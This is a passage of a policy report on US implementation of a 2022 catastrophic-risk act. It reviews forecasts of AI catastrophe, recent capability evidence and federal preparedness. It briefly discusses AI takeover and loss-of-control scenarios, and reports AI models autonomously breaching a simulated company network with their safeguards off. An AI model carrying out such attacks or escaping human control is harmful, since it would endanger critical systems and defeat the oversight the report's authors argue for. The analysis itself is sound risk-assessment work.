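The 2019 survey was similar to the others but not identical, so its lower figure does not show that researchers briefly became more optimistic. A larger follow-up, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), came out nine months before the assessment, which does not mention it. It surveyed 2,778 researchers and again found a median estimate of 5 percent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

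These surveys show that concern is common among people who build AI. They are a poor test of the 30-year verdict because "long-run" does not specify a date. Machine learning experts are also not necessarily experts on how wars start or how societies recover.

A fourth figure in the chapter, a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, does have a date. It comes from a study with 80 participants, 32 of them AI experts. The chapter does not name the study, but the details match the expert group in the 2022 tournament. The tournament's other 89 participants were superforecasters. The chapter omits their much lower forecasts, although the nuclear chapter gives both groups' figures. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

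| Median forecast | Experts on the threat | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.83% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Although the chapter is skeptical, it made AI look more dangerous by leaving out the superforecasters. Even their forecast for 2050 is more than three times the chance of a supereruption over the act's 30-year period. Both groups also thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100. The assessment could therefore have given a range for AI, as it did for nuclear war, but these forecasts don't prove that the risk is high.

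Neither group has turned out to be more reliable overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, compared with 24.6 percent for experts.

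However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change, and participants with better short-term records did not hold distinctive views on long-term risk. A person who underestimated AI's mathematical ability might still be right that AI will not kill a tenth of humanity, since that also depends on what people do with AI and how well they control it. These points support Willis and colleagues' low confidence in any probability, but not their decision to omit half of the evidence.

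More recent forecasts focus more on AI's progress and impact than on catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found wide disagreement among experts and considerable uncertainty within each expert's forecasts, with each accounting for about half of the total variation. Most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave only a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, but AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

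The same panel answered new questions in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, which is within the 30 years that the assessment considers. Anyone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely in that period therefore needs a reason other than slow AI progress, such as confidence that people will keep such systems under control.

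### Evidence since 2024

Two passages in the AI chapter are out of date. One describes existing systems as narrow, producing outputs relevant to a single kind of mental task, and the other reports a debate about whether rapid progress was a passing phase. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks how long a task can be, in terms of the time it takes a skilled person, for a model to complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tests made up largely of software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

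Of the assessment's pathways, hacking has changed the most. The chapter treats AI in critical infrastructure mainly as a weak point that hackers could exploit, for example by corrupting its training data, and gives little attention to AI systems carrying out attacks themselves. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

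The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test also used a company network rather than a national power grid, and a national blackout would not necessarily become a global catastrophe. But the result is good evidence for one step in a pathway that the assessment barely covered. "Little empirical evidence" no longer fairly describes what researchers know about AI's ability to attack computer systems, though it still describes what they know about the consequences for civilization.

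Evidence on complete pathways has grown more slowly. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin (2025) agrees that accounts of AI catastrophe have lacked concrete steps from current systems to disaster. Chin maps such steps for six risks, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. This approach resembles the storyline method that Willis and colleagues used for nuclear war but not for AI takeover. Mapping a scenario makes it easier to examine but does not show how likely it is. As of September 2025, Chin had found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting new ways to make biological weapons. The assessment's point that an attacker needs equipment and skill as well as information still holds.

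The description of AI as an amplifier of other dangers has also lasted. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes AI as worsening existing risks, including cyberattacks, manipulated media and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The finding that the risk depends on human decisions has also held up, although one RAND study gives little reason to expect good ones. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts over three rounds in January and February 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. The experts rated 11 types of measure for reducing the chance of a catastrophe and had doubts about most of them. They saw the most promise in voluntary safety standards and in incentives to find and disclose risks, and the least in stricter rules such as mandatory audits. They also thought comprehensive federal action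 unlikely within five to ten years. The study did not cover how likely a catastrophe was, and the experts answered before most of the recent advances.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, offers a reason not to infer too much from those advances. It accepts that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argues that human and organizational change will largely set the pace of its effects. This fits the assessment's view that whether AI disruption becomes a catastrophe depends mostly on the weaknesses of the systems around it. The argument is less reassuring about attacks, because a criminal with a capable model does not have to wait for a hospital or a utility to reorganize itself. The paper also calls societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, and the assessment's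 table of AI countermeasures includes almost nothing on it.

### Reception

Published responses contain little discussion of the AI chapter. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist known for work on climate and disasters, wrote about the assessment in *Global Existential Risks* two weeks after its release. He called it "well done" and praised the independence of the research center that produced it. He wrote mainly about climate change, which he stressed the assessment did not identify as an existential risk.

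*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) lists the assessment with several earlier overviews of the field and calls them helpful but too limited to explain how the field's research communities differ and have changed. It does not evaluate the assessment's judgment on AI. Its literature review found more publications on AI than on any other threat, with climate change a close second. The shortage that Willis and colleagues describe is therefore one of data and rigorous models rather than of publications.

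Pielke's main criticisms were that the assessment should cover more threats and that the government should update it every year or two. The second criticism is especially persuasive for AI, because the evidence has already changed so much and the act allows ten years between reports.

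## What has the government done under the act since?

The RAND assessment appears to be the only finished public work under the act. DHS may have sent Congress a report based on it, and FEMA may have started on the catastrophic incident annex, but neither document appears to be public. Their absence from the public record does not prove that officials did nothing, because the law does not require DHS to publish its report, and FEMA restricts access to some of its plans.

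| Duty | Deadline | Public record as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First report to Congress | 23 December 2023 | A charity refers to a DHS report, but no public copy is known |
| Annex to each federal interagency plan | None | No public copy is known |
| National exercise | 1 year after the annex | Unclear |
| Recommendations on readiness and legal powers | None | Unclear |
| Follow-up report | 1 year after the exercise | Unclear |
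| Second report to Congress | 23 December 2033 | Not yet due |

The most natural reading of the U.S. Code is that the ten years between reports start at the original deadline, so a late first report would not delay the second. DHS is free to report sooner.

### The report to Congress

The best evidence that DHS wrote its own report comes from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Its *Reducing global risks* states that the RAND assessment formed the basis for the department's "own report to Congress", but gives no date for that report. Founders Pledge is not a neutral source, because it helped pay for an advocacy group that works on the act. If its account is right, DHS probably missed the deadline too, since RAND's team searched the literature only three months before the report was due.

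Other writers treat the two documents as one. Pielke, for example, wrote that DHS had published the assessment, but RAND published it. If DHS only forwarded RAND's work, Congress never received the cumulative risk estimate that the act requires. DHS may instead have written its own report that included the estimate or reached a different judgment on AI, but outsiders cannot check.

### The annex and the exercise

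FEMA has four Federal Interagency Operational Plans to supplement, covering prevention, protection, mitigation, and response and recovery. For national security reasons, it withholds the prevention plan and an annex on protecting leaders and special events, though officials who need them can request copies. The new annex could exist in the same restricted form. Its strategy might well be sensitive, since it is meant for a country whose military is busy and whose local governments have stopped working. But the strategy must also cover campaigns to tell people which services to expect, and those would be of little use if the whole document stayed secret.

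FEMA has continued to write other annexes. The second edition of its *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025) sets out how federal agencies would help move people before or after a disaster. The plan is useful for that task, but it does not replace a strategy for feeding and sheltering people when much of the country's infrastructure has failed.

Federal plans already contained a Catastrophic Incident Annex when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could invoke it to speed up the national response. Congress titled its 2022 provision "Enhanced catastrophic incident annex", so the two can be confused, but a reference to the older annex is not evidence that FEMA has carried out the new duty.

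People outside government can't tell whether the annex exists, so they don't know whether the one-year period for holding the exercise has begun. The U.S. Code also lets the Secretary put the recommendations on readiness in the follow-up report, which could delay them for as long as the annex is delayed.

It is also unclear whether Congress has held a hearing on the act, appropriated money for it or asked for an audit. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA had only partially followed leading practices for risk assessment and information quality in its National Risk Index, a tool that compares natural hazards across the country. The audit was not oversight of the act, but it is a reason for caution about FEMA's ability to quantify AI risk, because the data on hurricanes and floods are much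 better.

### Global Shield

Global Shield is an international advocacy organization that works on global catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge lists Global Shield's launch among the 2023 results of its catastrophic risk fund. Congress had already passed the act by then, so Global Shield has worked to get the government to carry it out.

Six Founders Pledge members and the fund together provided $550,000 to meet what the charity called an urgent funding gap. The money let the team keep working and launch the organization. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, recommended two further grants totaling $2.32 million over two years. The work was to start in the United States and Australia.

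In September 2024, Global Shield hosted a policy summit where members of Congress and representatives of FEMA, RAND and other organizations discussed how to implement the act and what else Congress could do. RAND published its assessment the following month. The 2022 law had already required an assessment, and RAND's team had begun searching the literature a year before the summit, so Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* claims too much when it credits Global Shield with congressional action "leading to" the assessment. Global Shield may have helped to keep officials' attention on the work, but the sequence of events does not show that it did.

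Founders Pledge also reports that Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of federal continuity plans, which it calls outdated. The review would restore part of what Congress cut from the original bill. In 2022, Carson and Rogers had already asked for continuity planning to be tested, so the idea did not start with Global Shield. The evidence for Global Shield's role in securing the review comes from Founders Pledge, its funder.

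Less information is available about what Global Shield wants on AI. Open Philanthropy made its grants under its programs on AI risk and biosecurity, so it evidently expected the work to help with both. Founders Pledge describes efforts on the act and on continuity plans, which apply to many kinds of disaster and include no request specific to AI.

### New priorities in 2025 and 2026

On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. Its stated policy is that states, local governments and individuals should take a larger part in preparing for disasters. It called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and a national risk register within 240 days, or by 13 November 2025. The National Association of Counties stressed in *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness* that the order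 did not itself move any duties or costs to local governments.

According to IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026), the strategy came out on 24 June 2026. That was about a year late. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) still treats the register as future work, seven months after the deadline for developing it. The White House does not appear to have published one since.

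Neither document mentions the act, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But the strategy's priorities fit poorly with some of what the act requires. The strategy calls for officials to quantify risk using "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", while the act requires DHS to list threats even if they are very unlikely. An official could follow both for asteroids, which are improbable but well understood. A takeover by AI would be much easier to dismiss as speculative, especially after RAND's team described such scenarios as thought exercises. The strategy treats AI only as an asset for the country to build faster and use to modernize its systems.

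The strategy also rejects the "all-hazards" approach, which prepares for the effects that many disasters share. Under the strategy, governments would instead concentrate on the risks where investment brings the greatest return. There is a reasonable case for this, since preparing equally for everything wastes money. But the annex depends on all-hazards reasoning, which would also make it useful in a disaster involving AI.

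Other parts of the strategy would support the annex. The strategy calls for simpler plans for catastrophic incidents, exercises that simulate disrupted conditions, and households that keep basic supplies. It also reserves federal effort for events that no state can manage alone, the kind the annex covers. But the annex must assume that state and local governments have largely failed. Giving them more responsibility will not help in that situation unless the federal government keeps enough capacity to step in.

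### FEMA and USAID

Federal disaster capacity is in doubt. The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA has reported staff losses, shortages of disaster funds and operational strain as disasters have become more frequent and complex. In May 2026, a council that President Trump set up to review the agency made its final recommendations, which would shift more of the work to states. In June, however, FEMA (2026) declared itself fully prepared for the hurricane and wildfire seasons, with deployable teams and dozens of experienced coordinating officers. Even if that is right, being ready for a normal season is much easier than meeting the test in the act.

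Congress is considering its own reform, H.R. 4669. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* describes the bill's changes to aid for disaster survivors, grants for reducing future damage, and oversight of FEMA. The bill would also make FEMA an independent agency outside DHS. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator share the 2022 act's main duties, so they would then have to cooperate across two agencies instead of within one department. Independence might also give the Administrator more influence over other agencies, which carrying out the act requires.

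FEMA has supported responses to incidents that the Stafford Act does not cover. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* examines such cases and notes that Congress has added to the agency's responsibilities over the years. A disaster involving AI could need this kind of help, for instance if a cyberattack caused widespread disruption without the physical damage of a storm.

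The administration also dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025 and moved its remaining programs to the State Department. The act lists both agencies among those that must help with the assessment and the annex, so the government can still seek relief agreements with allies through the State Department, as the annex requires. But USAID ran American relief operations abroad, and when it closed, the government lost staff who knew how to get food and medicine into places where local authorities had stopped functioning.

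### A register or a report every ten years?

Officials would use the planned register to compare risks and decide where money should go, while the act's report is supposed to explain the worst risks to Congress, including how uncertain they are. No spending decision depends on the report. The March 2025 order requires the register to quantify risks to infrastructure, related systems and their users, and to inform federal budgets, intelligence work, and state and private investment. The national security adviser leads the work with the White House budget director, and they must revise the register at least every four years.

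For AI, the register's main advantage is its link to budgets. If AI appeared in it, agencies would have a reason to pay for defenses, and a four-year cycle would give them more chances to correct mistakes. But the order does not mention AI, and it covers only "natural and malign risks". That would include a criminal using AI to attack a power grid, but not an AI system that caused a blackout because its developers had made a mistake. The act is the better guide on this point because it explicitly covers accidents from emerging technologies.

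Ranking also depends heavily on estimates that nobody can verify. If an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of the US population, about 34 million people, then the superforecasters' 0.73 percent chance of one by 2050 implies about 250,000 expected deaths, and the experts' 5 percent implies 1.7 million. Both figures are far higher than the toll of an ordinary hurricane, so AI would rank near the top if officials accepted either forecast. It might not appear at all if they rejected both as speculation. Officials can present this disagreement in the act's report without settling it, which is an advantage when the evidence is this weak.

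The report's main weakness is the long wait for the next one. The act partly addresses this by requiring each report to propose better ways of assessing these risks "on an ongoing basis". DHS could use that provision to propose yearly updates on AI. The *2024 National Preparedness Report* is part of a yearly series that FEMA has already produced for 11 years, although the March 2025 order put the presidential directive behind it under review.

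The register is fragile in a different way, since a later president could cancel it with a signature. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and not the senator who co-sponsored the act, has proposed putting resilience planning into law. His bill, the *National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security Act of 2026* (Peters, 2026), would amend the National Security Act of 1947 to require a national resilience strategy. That would make the strategy harder to abandon, but it would not by itself ensure that anyone considered AI catastrophes.

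Four years is also a long time in AI, so neither document can serve as a warning system. FAS has proposed that the government track a few indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own and how much AI research they can do, and decide in advance how to respond to each change. A program that tests new models could supply some of the data for these indicators.

The administration has started to address AI risks separately from the act. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it asked developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The order also directs national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks. Much of it concerns cybersecurity, according to the House Republican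 Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). With early access, officials could learn what a new model can do far sooner than they would from a report every ten years. DHS and FEMA would still have to work out what a serious failure could do to the country and how people would get food and water afterward.
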